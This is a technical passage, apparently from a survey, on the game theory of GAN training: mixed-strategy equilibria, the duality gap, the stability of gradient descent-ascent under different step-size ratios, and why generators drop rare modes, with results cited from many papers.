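A much wider class of games has an equilibrium if the players can randomise their moves. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's moves. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1950 that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if both players' sets of moves are compact and the payoff is continuous. *DUEL* (2026) applies his theorem to a game in which two neural networks, a challenger and a solver, train against each other.

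*An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the benefit of a mixed strategy. A player who must commit to a single move can lose every round, but one who commits to choosing at random breaks even on average. In a GAN, a mixed strategy for the generator means drawing each sample from one of several generators. Because V is linear in p_G, this has the same effect as using one generator with more varied output.

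Arora and colleagues proved a bound on how many generators are enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing its move. If the discriminator has p weights and each generator can approximate any point mass as closely as desired, a number of generators proportional to p·log(p/ε)/ε² is enough. The generators are weighted equally, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 on every input. The constant of proportionality depends on the networks' smoothness and on the range of the objective. That range must be bounded, so the theorem covers the original GAN only if its logarithm is modified so that it cannot fall to minus infinity.

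The proof starts with an infinite mixture of point masses distributed like the data. It then samples finitely many of them at random and shows that no discriminator with p weights can distinguish the two mixtures by more than ε. Such a discriminator therefore can't tell the finite mixture from the data by more than ε, even though every generator in it has collapsed to a single point. The finite mixture might still miss modes that a larger discriminator would detect.

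Arora and colleagues also showed how to fold the mixture into a single network with one extra layer and roughly p² weights. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) extended this idea in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* to explain why training a single pair of networks can work. Although the payoff is not convex-concave in the weights, a larger network can imitate an average of several smaller ones, so the set of available functions is almost convex. They proved that one pair of sufficiently large networks can reach an approximate equilibrium of a game between players of limited capacity. The theorem requires a payoff that is linear in each player's model, so it covers the Wasserstein GAN but not the original objective.

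This is compatible with Farnia and Ozdaglar's negative result, in which a linear generator cannot imitate a mixture of two shifted normal distributions. Restricting the players so that the payoff becomes convex-concave also guarantees an equilibrium. *Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) does this by replacing deep networks with linear maps.

Researchers have used far smaller mixtures than the theorems require. Arora and colleagues trained five generators against five discriminators on CIFAR-10 and raised the Inception score of a standard convolutional GAN from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with five times as many parameters reached 7.34, so size alone did not account for the gain. Some members of the mixture tended to drop out during training, so Arora and colleagues added a penalty to keep the mixture weights close to equal.

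*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) treats the GAN as a finite game in mixed strategies and reports less mode collapse than with ordinary training. *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) optimises distributions over network weights and reports better results than standard optimisers that look for a single generator and discriminator pair.

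Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg GAN*, connected mixtures of generators directly to Goodfellow's account. They argued that if gradient training favours neither order, a large gap between the min-max and max-min values may make training unstable. They trained several generators against one discriminator and proved that the gap shrinks as the number of generators grows. Bringing the gap below ε takes a number of generators proportional to 1/ε, whereas the bound of Arora and colleagues grows as 1/ε². This holds if the objective is concave in the discriminator's weights; otherwise there is an extra term that adding generators does not remove.

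On a ring of eight clusters, a GAN with eight generators covered every cluster. Enlarging a single generator recovered some missing clusters but did not eliminate mode collapse. On CIFAR-10, the multi-generator method reached an FID of 26.76, compared with 31.34 for earlier GANs with several generators.

These results are weak evidence that the gap causes collapse. The number of generators in the theorem grows with the number of discriminator weights, so it would be very large for a real network. Eight generators may help simply because each one can cover a different cluster. In the ideal game, the max-min order still permits every kind of collapse even though the gap is zero.

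### The duality gap of a trained GAN

A related quantity measures how far a particular pair of networks is from equilibrium. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed using the duality gap for this:

gap(G, D) = max_D′ V(G, D′) − min_G′ V(G′, D)

The first term is the value if only the discriminator changes its move, and the second is the value if only the generator does. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is at least as large as the difference between the min-max and max-min values, so in the one-point game no pair can have a gap below 0.431.

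Grnarova and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or twice that on the scale of V used here. The first term is −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_G). The second is at most −log 4, because the generator could always choose the data distribution, against which no discriminator can bring V above −log 4. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the bound. If the data are ten equally common digits, a generator that draws only 1s has a gap of −0.335 + 1.386 = 1.051 when D is 1/2 everywhere, even though the pair solves the max-min problem.

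The gap is hard to compute for real networks. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. Grnarova and colleagues estimated it by copying each network and training the copy for a fixed number of steps while its opponent stayed frozen. A small estimate may therefore mean only that the copy failed to find a better move. Also, in games with no Nash equilibrium, the gap cannot reach zero even for the best generator. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) addresses this with a version based on the proximal equilibrium.

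When Grnarova and colleagues compared four GANs on CIFAR-10, the estimated gap ranked them in the same order as FID did. Within the runs of an unregularised GAN, however, the gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32, while that of its first term alone was 0.88. The first term is the generator's value in the min-max order and depends only on the generator. The second term depends on how easily a new generator could exploit the current discriminator, and this weakness may get worse while the images improve.

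They also trained a GAN on MNIST that collapsed onto one digit class and stayed there. Its estimated gap stayed flat above zero, so the networks had not reached a Nash equilibrium, and at least one could still have improved with the other held fixed.

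## Which order gradient descent-ascent follows

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria, as it did in the collapsed GAN of Grnarova and colleagues. If Goodfellow's account is right, such points should belong to the max-min order. The second derivatives of V show which order a point belongs to, and the step-size ratio γ helps determine whether small gradient steps stay near that point.

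### Stable fixed points

Let x be the weights of the player that minimises V (the generator in a GAN) and y the weights of the player that maximises V (the discriminator). GDA can settle only at a fixed point, where the gradients of V with respect to x and y are both zero. Training noise keeps pushing the weights off such a point, so it must also be stable, meaning that GDA returns to it after a small push.

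Linear stability tests this by treating V as a quadratic near the fixed point. Suppose that x and y are single numbers, measured from the fixed point, and let a = ∂²V/∂x², b = ∂²V/∂x∂y and c = ∂²V/∂y². If the steps are very small, GDA follows the flow

dx/dt = −(ax + by)

dy/dt = γ(bx + cy)

The solutions combine terms of the form e^(λt), where the two values of λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of coefficients. Both terms die out if both eigenvalues have negative real parts, and an imaginary part makes the path rotate. For a pair of equations, this requires the eigenvalues to have a negative sum and a positive product. The sum is γc − a and the product is γ(b² − ac), so the fixed point is stable if

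a > γc and b² > ac

With more weights the matrix is larger, but the test is the same: every eigenvalue must have a negative real part.

### Local versions of the two orders

Jin and colleagues defined solutions of the game for players who can make only small moves. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player gains from a small move while the other stays still. At a local minimax point (x*, y*), the minimiser moves first and the maximiser may reply, also by a small move. Formally, there must be a function h(δ) that shrinks to zero with δ, such that for every small enough δ

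V(x*, y) ≤ V(x*, y*) ≤ max V(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y*

whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. The left-hand inequality means that y* is the best reply to x* among nearby moves. The right-hand inequality means that the minimiser can't gain from a small move once the maximiser has replied to it. A local maximin point has the same definition with the players swapped, so the maximiser moves first.

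The second derivatives a, b and c identify each kind of point. Near a fixed point, V differs from its value there by ½(ax² + 2bxy + cy²). If c is negative, the maximiser's best reply to a small x is y = −bx/c, which makes the difference ½(a − b²/c)x². The minimiser's best choice nearby is therefore x = 0 if a − b²/c is positive. The table gives the conditions for the strict version of each kind of point, where subscripts denote matrices of second derivatives.

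| Kind of point | One number per player | Many weights per player |
|---|---|---|
| Local Nash | a > 0 and c < 0 | V_xx positive definite, V_yy negative definite |
| Local minimax | c < 0 and a − b²/c > 0 | V_yy negative definite, V_xx − V_xy V_yy⁻¹ V_yx positive definite |
| Local maximin | a > 0 and c − b²/a < 0 | V_xx positive definite, V_yy − V_yx V_xx⁻¹ V_xy negative definite |

A positive definite matrix means V curves upwards in every direction, and a negative definite matrix means it curves downwards in every direction. A strict local minimax point therefore requires the discriminator to be at a peak of V with the generator held fixed, but the generator need not be at a trough. A strict local maximin point requires the generator to be at a trough, but the discriminator need not be at a peak. A point that satisfies both definitions is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

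Local solutions need not agree with global ones. Jin and colleagues show this with V = 0.2xy − cos y, where x lies between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0, y = π and y = −π both maximise V. For positive x, π gives a higher value than −π, and for negative x, −π does better. Moving x either way therefore raises the maximum of V, so x = 0 solves the min-max problem. But GDA can't settle there. When y is near π, the slope of V in x is about 0.2π, so x falls to −1, while y stays near π because small steps can't take it to −π.

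GDA can't come to rest at the collapsed solutions of the ideal max-min game either, because the discriminator's gradient is not zero there. If GDA does come to rest at a collapsed generator, the discriminator can't be giving every input a score of 1/2.

### Two quadratic games

Jin and colleagues illustrate a local minimax point with

V = −x² + 5xy − y²

Here a = −2, b = 5 and c = −2. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0 the minimiser can lower V by moving x in either direction. But if the maximiser can reply, it chooses y = 2.5x, which makes V equal to 5.25x², so the minimiser's best choice is x = 0. The origin is therefore a local minimax point. It is not a local maximin point, because if the maximiser commits first, the minimiser can lower V without limit.

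The condition b² > ac holds because 25 > 4. The condition a > γc becomes −2 > −2γ, so the origin is stable only if γ > 1. At γ = 1 the flow circles the origin, and below 1 it spirals outwards. Between 1 and about 23 it spirals inwards, and above that it approaches the origin without rotating.

The second game comes from Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2020), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*:

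V = x² + 10xy + y²

Now a = 2, b = 10 and c = 2. With x fixed, the maximiser can raise V without limit by moving y far enough, so the origin is not a local minimax point. If the maximiser commits to y first, the minimiser replies with x = −5y and V becomes −24y². The maximiser then does best with y = 0, so the origin is a local maximin point. The origin is stable if 2 > 2γ, that is, if γ < 1.

Schäfer and colleagues ran simultaneous GDA on this game with three pairs of step sizes. The product of the two step sizes is always 0.0009, so only their ratio changes. The fourth column, calculated from the eigenvalues, gives the factor by which the distance from the origin changes per step in the long run.

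| Step for x | Step for y | γ | Factor per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 1/9 | 0.963 | converges to the origin |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.042 | diverges slowly |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 | 1.116 | diverges quickly |

GDA can therefore solve the max-min problem if the minimiser is the faster player. In the first run, it settles where y is the maximiser's worst nearby choice if x stays at 0.

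### Very large and very small ratios

Jin and colleagues proved a general version of the first result. As γ goes to infinity, the stable points of GDA are the strict local minimax points, with possible exceptions at degenerate fixed points, where V_yy has a zero eigenvalue and V is therefore flat to second order in some direction of the maximiser's weights. This happens because a much faster discriminator reaches a local best reply before the generator has moved noticeably. The generator then descends on the value of V after that reply, which matches the min-max order.

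Swapping the players' roles gives the corresponding result for max-min. GDA takes the same steps if the discriminator minimises −V and the generator maximises it, but the step-size ratio becomes 1/γ. As γ shrinks towards 0, the stable points are therefore the strict local maximin points, with possible exceptions where V is flat to second order in some direction of the generator's weights. In this local sense, Goodfellow's remark that simultaneous training often behaves like max-min is correct for a generator that learns much faster than its discriminator.

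At ratios near 1, neither theorem applies. Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every γ, but Jin and colleagues showed that for any fixed ratio there is a game with an unstable local minimax point. There is also a game with a stable point of neither kind. For γ = 1, their example of the latter is

V = (x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁²) + (−½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²)

This game is the sum of two separate games. The origin is a local maximin point of the first, where it is stable for γ below 2, and a local minimax point of the second, where it is stable for γ above 1/2. In the combined game, the origin is stable for γ between 1/2 and 2, but it is neither a local minimax nor a local maximin point. Training a real GAN at γ = 1 could likewise follow the max-min order in some directions of the weights and the min-max order in others, and so follow neither overall.

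Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite ratio is enough, which matters because an infinite one can't be used in practice. Each strict local minimax point is stable at every ratio above some threshold γ*, and any other sufficiently regular fixed point becomes unstable above some finite ratio of its own. They also showed how to compute these thresholds, and their method gave the exact value, 2, in a quadratic game where each player controls two numbers. The threshold depends on the point, so no single ratio is large enough for every game.

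One of their examples has a fixed point at the origin that is neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point. GDA converged to the origin with γ = 0.75. From the same start with γ = 5 or 12, it reached a nearby local Nash equilibrium instead.

The ratio can also determine which of several stable points GDA reaches. In another of their games, GDA started from x = −10, y = −2. It reached a Nash equilibrium at about (10.6, −9.0) with γ = 1, but with any larger ratio it reached a local minimax point much closer to the start, at about (−11.0, −11.0). Changing γ could therefore change which solution a GAN reaches, even if both solutions are stable at the new ratio.

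### Simultaneous and alternating steps

In the earlier game V = xy, the flow circles the equilibrium for every γ, because a = c = 0 makes the eigenvalues purely imaginary. V has no curvature in either player's variable, so the equilibrium is degenerate for both theorems.

With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the outward spiral described earlier multiplies the distance from the origin by about 145 in 1,000 steps. With alternating steps of size η, the second player uses the first player's new position:

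x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx′

Substitution shows that x² + y² − ηxy stays constant from round to round. For η below 2, its level curves are ellipses, so the players cycle around one without converging to the origin or diverging. The min-max and max-min problems both have value 0 in this game, so neither the spiral nor the cycle indicates which order the updates follow.

As the steps shrink toward zero, simultaneous and alternating GDA follow the same flow, so alternation can matter only because actual steps have a finite size. The table shows its effect in the three games when both players use steps of 0.03, again measured as the long-run change in distance per round.

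| Game | The origin is | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x² + 5xy − y² | local minimax | 1.009 | 0.998 |
| x² + 10xy + y² | local maximin | 1.042 | 0.998 |
| xy | Nash, degenerate | 1.0005 | 1 |

In the first two games, alternating the updates turns slow divergence into very slow convergence. The effect is the same at the local minimax point and the local maximin point, and the convergence factors don't change if y steps before x. Letting the discriminator step first in each round therefore doesn't make training follow either the min-max or the max-min order.

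Recent work on alternating updates mostly concerns whether GDA converges and how fast. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) calls alternating updates the more natural model of GAN training, because each network adjusts to the other's latest output.

*Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) studies GDA with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. In three random 100-dimensional games, alternating updates converged faster than simultaneous updates at the same settings. In some other test games, only alternating updates converged.

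The strongest recent guarantees are for matrix games, in which each player assigns probabilities to a finite set of moves. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan and Iyengar (2025) showed that the average of T alternating steps approaches equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/T. Their proof requires either an equilibrium that gives every move positive probability or a start close to the equilibrium.

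Nan, Kroer and colleagues removed both conditions and checked the proof by computer in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026). They bound the duality gap of the averaged moves by 15/(2ηT) when the step size η is below a limit that depends on the game. The known rate for simultaneous steps is slower, proportional to 1/√T.

But only the averages converge. Nan and colleagues give a game with two moves per player in which the latest pair of moves stays away from equilibrium no matter how small the steps are. In a GAN, averaging the generator's moves would mean mixing the outputs of all the generators seen during training rather than using the last one. The min-max and max-min values are equal in every matrix game, so these theorems can't show which order GDA follows when the values differ.

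### Two outcomes with a learned discriminator

The earlier example, with data that are A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, can now include a discriminator that learns by gradient steps. Let p be the generator's probability of A, and let u and v be the discriminator's scores for A and B. Then

V = 0.7 log u + 0.3 log v + p log(1 − u) + (1 − p) log(1 − v)

V is linear in p and concave in u and v. Its slopes are all zero at only one point, where p = 0.7 and both scores are 1/2. The second derivatives there are 0 for p, −5.6 for u and −2.4 for v. The mixed derivatives are −2 for p and u, and 2 for p and v. At γ = 1, the eigenvalues of the flow solve

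λ³ + 8λ² + 21.44λ + 32 = 0

The solutions are about −4.99 and −1.51 ± 2.04i. All the real parts are negative, so the true mixture is stable.

It is also stable at every other ratio. With time measured in generator steps, the equation becomes

λ³ + 8γλ² + (8γ + 13.44γ²)λ + 32γ² = 0

By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, all roots of a cubic with positive coefficients have negative real parts if the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here the product is 64γ² + 107.52γ³, which exceeds the last coefficient, 32γ², for every positive γ.

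Convergence does not depend on starting nearby either. Consider a weighted squared distance from the solution:

S = (p − 0.7)² + [(u − ½)² + (v − ½)²]/γ

Because V is linear in p and concave in the scores, S changes at a rate of at most 2[V(0.7, u, v) − V(p, ½, ½)]. V(p, ½, ½) is −log 4 for every p, and V(0.7, u, v) is less than −log 4 unless both scores are ½. S therefore falls whenever either score differs from ½. If both scores are ½ but p is wrong, the discriminator immediately moves away from ½ and S starts to fall again. With small enough steps, p reaches 0.7 from any start.

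The ratio does change the path. When γ = 1, each swing of p around 0.7 near the solution is about 1% as large as the one before, compared with about 64% when γ = 0.01. If γ is 0.01 and the discriminator starts at its best reply to p = 0.5, the generator moves to p = 1 before the scores have changed much. It then produces only A until the score of B overtakes that of A, which takes more than ten times as long as reaching p = 1 did. Stopping training in that period would leave a fully collapsed generator, even though the game has no stable collapsed point.

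The order of play can change the outcome GDA settles on only if V is not convex-concave. V stops being convex-concave when the players choose neural network weights instead of p, u and v.

### Faster discriminators in neural GANs

Even with neural networks, a GAN that has learned the data perfectly may not be sensitive to γ. Fiez and Ratliff considered a solution at which the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 throughout a neighbourhood of the data. A small change to the generator then leaves every score at 1/2, so V_xx is zero. The solution therefore cannot be a strict local Nash equilibrium or a strict local maximin point, since both require V to curve upwards in the generator's weights.

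Stability at such a solution can depend on a gradient penalty, an extra term that discourages the discriminator from changing its score steeply between similar images. In a toy example, all the data is at 0, the generator produces a single point x, and the discriminator has slope y. Without a penalty, GDA circles the solution at every ratio, as it does for V = xy. Fiez and Ratliff proved that with a penalty, the solution is a strict local minimax point and is stable at every positive γ, both in this example and for neural networks under some regularity assumptions. A fast generator therefore does not necessarily drive a GAN away from the data distribution, at least if the generator can represent that distribution and starts close to it.

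A larger γ did not always speed up convergence in the toy example. With a weak penalty, the networks reached the solution faster at γ = 8 than at γ = 16, although the path at γ = 8 still rotated. At γ = 16, the fast discriminator removed the rotation, but the generator's slow approach limited the speed.

Developers had already been using different learning rates for the two networks. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), by Martin Heusel and colleagues, proves that training with separate rates converges to a local Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the discriminator converges whenever the generator's weights are fixed, and that the generator then converges to a minimum against that discriminator. The second assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Without it, the theorem of Jin and colleagues guarantees only a local minimax point, where the generator need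 not be at a minimum of its own loss.

According to Fiez and Ratliff, the 2017 experiments showed better FID with separate learning rates on several image datasets. Most of these experiments compared one fixed ratio with several shared learning rates, and they used constant step sizes, which the theory did not cover.

Fiez and Ratliff instead fixed the generator's initial step size at 0.0001 and varied the ratio γ. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with γ set to 1, 2, 4 and 8 and two strengths of gradient penalty, repeating every setting three times. They found that a faster discriminator could improve FID and stability substantially, but the best ratio depended on the penalty's strength. These GANs used the non-saturating loss and an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, so the theorems apply to them only approximately.

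The improvement is consistent with Goodfellow's account but is weak evidence for it. FID can improve because images become sharper, more varied, or both. A faster discriminator could also help by damping the rotation, an effect unrelated to the order of play.

### Where trained GANs settle

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the second derivatives of the losses of trained GANs. They trained the non-saturating GAN and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the best-performing weights from each run, they used the size of the gradients to check whether the networks were near a fixed point, and the eigenvalues of the joint system to check whether that point was stable. They used the second derivatives of each network's own loss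 to check whether the network was at a minimum of that loss with the other held still.

Most of the GANs were near a stable fixed point, but every generator was at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a minimum. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. All of these GANs still performed well.

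A generator can stay at a saddle point because the discriminator reacts when the generator moves. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off. For the same reason, the origin of −x² + 5xy − y² is stable when γ is above 1.

These measurements count against the view that successful GANs settle at solutions of the max-min problem. At a local maximin point, the generator must be at a minimum of its loss against the fixed discriminator, and a single direction of clear descent rules that out. The measurements agree with the tests by Farnia and Ozdaglar, in which the generator quickly lowered its loss once the discriminator was frozen. They do not prove that the GANs settled at local minimax points, because Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues, and the discriminator was at a saddle on CIFAR-10, which is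 incompatible with a local minimax point as well. For the non-saturating loss, all these comparisons hold only by analogy.

When the non-saturating GAN was trained on MNIST, the generator's step size was 0.0002 and the discriminator's was 0.00005, so γ was only 1/4. The mirror theorem associates small ratios with local maximin points, which makes it more surprising that this generator also ended at a saddle. However, 1/4 may be too large for the theorem to apply, and the optimiser rescaled the steps, so the networks' actual speeds may not have been in that ratio.

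Berard and colleagues also found rotation in every GAN they trained. They followed the straight line from the initial to the final weights and measured the angle between this line and the gradients along it. Near the end of the line, the angle changed as expected for rotation around a fixed point, and the joint system had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. This could explain why plain gradient steps did not settle even on the mixture of two bell curves. Most of their reported results therefore come from extragradient methods, in which each network takes a trial step and then uses the gradient from the trial position. With Adam, a standard optimiser, training sometimes ended at unstable points.

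Neither group measured how many modes the generator covered as γ changed. Fiez and Ratliff varied γ but scored the images only by FID, while Berard and colleagues did not vary γ systematically. The matrix games and random test games used to compare simultaneous with alternating updates have no data modes to count. If collapsed generators sit at local maximin points, raising γ far enough should make those points unstable and let the generator recover the missing modes. Berard and colleagues' method could directly test whether a collapsed GAN is at such a point by checking whether its generator is at a minimum of its own loss. However, they applied the method only to the best weights of each run.

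## Which modes the generator keeps

Under Goodfellow's account, the "most probable" modes should survive a collapse. That phrase can mean the mode with the highest data density, the highest discriminator score, or the largest basin of attraction (the mode to which gradient steps bring the most generated samples). These can be different modes even in simple data.

### Density, score and attraction

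The optimal discriminator ranks points by the ratio p_data/p_G, so its top-scoring mode is the densest one only if the generator spreads its output roughly evenly. In the earlier example with two outcomes, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, A scores higher against a generator that produces each half the time. Suppose instead that the generator produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. The scores are then

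D*(A) = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8) = 0.467

D*(B) = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6

The generator now gains by producing more B, although A is more than twice as common in the data.

A mode's peak density also differs from its share of the data. Suppose 90% of the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the other 10% follow a distant one with standard deviation 0.1. The smaller mode has the higher peak density, about 0.40 compared with 0.36 for the larger mode. Experiments usually measure shares because the density of real images is hard to estimate.

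Attraction depends on where the generator's samples already are. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using one-dimensional data with one common mode and two rare ones. The common mode is centred at 0 and holds 90% of the data, and the rare modes are centred at −10 and 10 and hold 5% each. All three are normal distributions with variance 1. The table shows what happens to two generators, each paired with its own optimal discriminator.

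| Generator's samples | Score at 0 | Score at −10 and 10 | Where small steps take the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal around 0, variance 1 | 0.474 | almost 1 | almost all stay near 0 |
| spread evenly from −20 to 20 | 0.935 | 0.444 | 26.5% to 0, 36.7% to each rare mode |

The first generator misses both rare modes, and the discriminator scores them almost 1. But between −3 and 3, where 99.7% of the generator's samples lie, the score varies by less than a billionth, which is too flat to guide samples to the missing modes. With the second generator, the common mode has the highest score, but each rare mode attracts more samples than the common one because the rare modes' basins start only about 5.3 from the centre and cover most of the range. The last column assumes that each sample moves freely while the discriminator stays fixed.

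The first generator keeps the densest mode because of where its samples are, not because of the order of play. Its discriminator is optimal, so by Danskin's theorem the generator has the correct min-max gradient, but this gradient is too small to move it.

Trained discriminators also make errors. Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, warned that a discriminator can have maxima in the wrong places, and showed samples that a discriminator trained on CelebA scored at 1.0. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a face generator, was biased against some groups, especially Black men, and scored men with long hair lower than men with short hair. The colours in the training data did not fully explain its colour biases. An optimal discriminator would give a face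 a low score only if the generator was producing too many such faces. A low score from a trained discriminator could also be an error, so the score is an unreliable guide to how common a face is.

### Why modes near the samples have an advantage

Che and colleagues argued that the generator keeps large modes because they attract more of its samples. When the discriminator scores real images from every mode close to 1, the generator is not penalized for missing some modes, so which ones it keeps depends on where its samples are. For most z, the gradient pushes the generated sample towards a major mode. A minor mode attracts only samples that are already very close to it, and few values of z, or none, may produce such samples.

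This explains well why a missing mode stays missing, but less well why the generator should keep the common modes, because the argument depends on how much space a mode takes up and where the samples start. In the example on the line, the generator's samples started evenly spread and most of them moved to the rare modes. Common modes would have the advantage if they also covered a larger region, which is plausible for images but not guaranteed.

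Che and colleagues proposed a remedy that indirectly tests whether the generator may keep only the most probable modes. They trained an encoder, a network that maps a real image back to a value of z, and rewarded the generator for turning that z into a realistic copy of the image. Every real image, however rare, then contributes a gradient near its own mode. They tested the remedy on images of three digits side by side, which form 1,000 modes with unequal probabilities. The average number of missing modes fell from 204.7 to 32.1 in one of four test sets and from 204.3 to 71.5 in another. These counts do not separate rare modes from common ones, so they support the remedy more than the claim that the most probable modes survive.

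Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, describe how generated samples influence each other through their shared weights. They use a path kernel, which accumulates over training how strongly a change in the weights that moves one output also moves another. If the discriminator is always optimal and the steps are very small, the output for z moves at the rate

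dG(z)/dt = E_z′[K(z, z′) · c(z′)]

c(z′) = D*(y) · [∇log p_data(y) − ∇log p_G(y)], where y = G(z′)

Here c(z′) is the correction at the sample y, and K(z, z′) measures how strongly the outputs for z and z′ are currently linked. The correction's first gradient pulls the sample towards regions where the data is denser, and the second pushes it away from regions where the generator's output is already dense.

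Near a well-separated mode, the pull of the data does not depend on how common the mode is, because multiplying a density by a constant leaves the gradient of its logarithm unchanged. Rarity matters only through the factor D*. But the kernel K can cause a correction towards one mode to move the generator's other outputs too. Suppose ten values of z are equally likely, K is 1 for every pair, and the correction is +1 for nine of them and −1 for the tenth. All ten outputs then move by +0.8, so the tenth moves away from its own mode. If K were zero between different values of z, the tenth would move towards its mode.

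Guo and colleagues say that this explains how a preference spreads but not how it begins. They attribute its beginning to uninformative gradients and weak penalties for missing modes. Also, the nine values of z in the example are a majority of the generator's output, which may not match the majority in the data.

### Why rarity itself might matter

The penalty for losing a rare mode is small even in the min-max order. If a generator loses a mode that holds a small share ε of the data and otherwise matches the data, its objective rises by about ε·log 2. In the example on the line, losing both rare modes, which together hold a tenth of the data, raises the objective only from −1.386 to −1.314.

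Zhong and colleagues argue that, for statistical distances in general, a model that cannot fit everything may get a lower distance by neglecting rare modes and fitting the common ones better. They tested several methods on two-dimensional data in which one mode had 400 times as many points as the other. A GAN missed the rare mode, but so did a variational autoencoder and the expectation-maximisation algorithm, neither of which uses a discriminator, so a model can lose a rare mode without adversarial training.

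Random sampling may also cause the generator to drop rare modes. The discriminator trains on small batches of real examples, and Schreurs, Fanuel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks* that a batch can miss rare modes. If a mode makes up 1.2% of the data, about 46% of batches of 64 contain no example of it. If it has 100 examples among 60,100, about 90% of such batches contain none. These gaps do not bias the discriminator's gradient on average, because the batches that do include the mode over-represent it. But they make the discriminator's scores for that mode noisier, and the generator trains on those scores.

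In a simplified GAN that can be solved exactly, rare features can fall below a threshold for learning. Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, study a linear generator and a discriminator whose score is quadratic in the data. The strength λ of a feature is its average squared size over all the data, so a feature found in only one class counts in proportion to that class's probability. Let τ be the discriminator's learning rate, γ the step-size ratio and η the noise level, which is the same in real and generated data. If the discriminator learns faster than the generator and the generator's features have the right strengths, the generator can learn a feature and stably recover it when

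τη² < λ < 2γτη²

With τ = 0.1, γ = 10 and η = 1, λ must lie between 0.1 and 2 for the generator to recover a feature stably. Suppose a feature has strength 4 in one class and is absent from the others. If that class makes up 1% of the data, λ is 0.04 and the generator does not learn the feature. At 5%, λ is 0.2 and the generator can learn it. At 60%, λ is 2.4, which is too strong for stable recovery. Weak features that tend to occur together can also jointly cross the lower threshold.

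Increasing the discriminator's learning rate τ raises the lower threshold, so a faster discriminator can make weak features harder to learn. This conflicts with the prediction that a stronger discriminator should bring back missing modes.

However, the model represents modes poorly. Its discriminator depends only on second moments, which are the average squares and products of the features. When Bond and Doğan compared two mixtures and a single normal distribution, all with the same second moments, the training curves differed by at most 0.0039. This discriminator therefore cannot distinguish a rare class with a strong feature from a common class with a weak one. Bond and Doğan present their results as hypotheses to investigate in deeper networks.

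### Tests with rare classes

Benchmarks in which all modes are equally common, such as the usual ring of eight clusters, cannot show whether common modes survive more often. Schreurs and colleagues therefore used a ring in which four of the eight clusters were only 5% as common as the other four. They counted a cluster as covered if at least 50 of 10,000 generated samples fell near its centre. Over ten runs, an ordinary GAN covered 5.0 clusters on average, and in the run they plotted, the missing clusters were the rare ones. A generator that matched the data would have covered all eight, with about 119 samples in each rare cluster.

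The result was different on a grid of 25 clusters, ten of them rare. The GAN covered only 8.3 clusters on average, so it must have missed at least 6.7 of the 15 common ones. The grid is a poor test of whether the GAN keeps rare clusters, because even a perfect copy of the data would put only about 32 samples in each, fewer than the 50 required for coverage.

Schreurs and colleagues ran similar tests on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, again making the rare classes 5% as common as the others. The expected counts in the table follow from that ratio.

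| Training data | Rare classes | Expected per 10,000 images | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits 0, 1 and 2 | 2 | 244 | 129 |
| all ten digits | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 95 each | 123, 137, 81, 161 and 161 |
| aeroplanes and frogs | aeroplanes | 476 | 261 |
| aeroplanes, cars and frogs | frogs | 244 | 18 |

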